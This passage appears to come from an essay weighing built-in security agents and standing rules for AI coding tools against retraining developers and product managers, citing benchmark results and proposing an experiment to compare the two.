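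Boaz Barzel of Ox Security, which sells security tools, wants to build most of this work into the agents. He argues that traditional security checks suited monthly releases but can't keep up with hundreds of changes a day (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Need Built-In Security for Agentic Development Era*). Under his proposal, security agents would attack every change and repair most of the problems they find, and people would handle only the complex or unfamiliar ones.

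Barzel's company would benefit if customers agreed, but the argument has real support. Nobody can carefully read 45 times as much code as before. A standing rule reaches the agent on every task, while many developers never take a course, and those who do may forget it within months. One sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure, working programs, and few courses are likely to cost so little and help so quickly.

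This argument is strongest for flaws that an exact rule can prevent. An employer has less reason to teach every programmer how to parse a message safely if an agent writes the parser, a second agent attacks it and the project automatically rejects pickle. Today's agents still miss many of these flaws, but better models or stricter checks could plausibly catch much of what they miss.

### The case for training people differently

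The opposing argument is that people still decide what the agent should achieve. They set the speed target, define what customers may share and approve the result. If a manager asks for the lowest possible time to first token and doesn't mention privacy, a shared cache is a sensible way to meet the request. A second agent given the same incomplete request has no basis for flagging the cache.

The benchmark results fit this argument well. Agents did worst on information exposure, where the right answer depends on a policy nobody had written down, and the general reminder barely helped. Kharma and colleagues' experiment also gives some evidence that training helps developers tell an AI model who may access what.

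Relying on people to approve the code is less convincing. *Security of LLM-generated Code* points out that developers use AI to save time, so it is odd to expect them to spend that time checking the code. They may also trust the code too much or miss its flaws, as many of Braz and colleagues' reviewers did. Someone who approves a 4,500-line change may know only that the tests passed.

Both arguments can be right about different people. A developer who mainly directs agents probably needs less practice in writing safe parsers and more in stating requirements, testing protections and questioning sudden speedups. A product manager who sets latency targets may need some of this training too, although few secure coding courses are aimed at product managers. People who write standing rules or maintain shared libraries need deeper knowledge than before, because agents will repeat their choices.

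No published experiment seems to have compared these options directly. Researchers could give trained and untrained developers the same agents, half with a good set of standing rules and half without. If the rules helped everyone equally and training added nothing, an employer could spend the money on the rules. If trained developers still did better, the most informative tasks would be those where the code didn't contain the necessary policy. For example, a contract might forbid reusing one customer's work for another, and an agent that hadn't been given the contract would need someone to tell it about the restriction.
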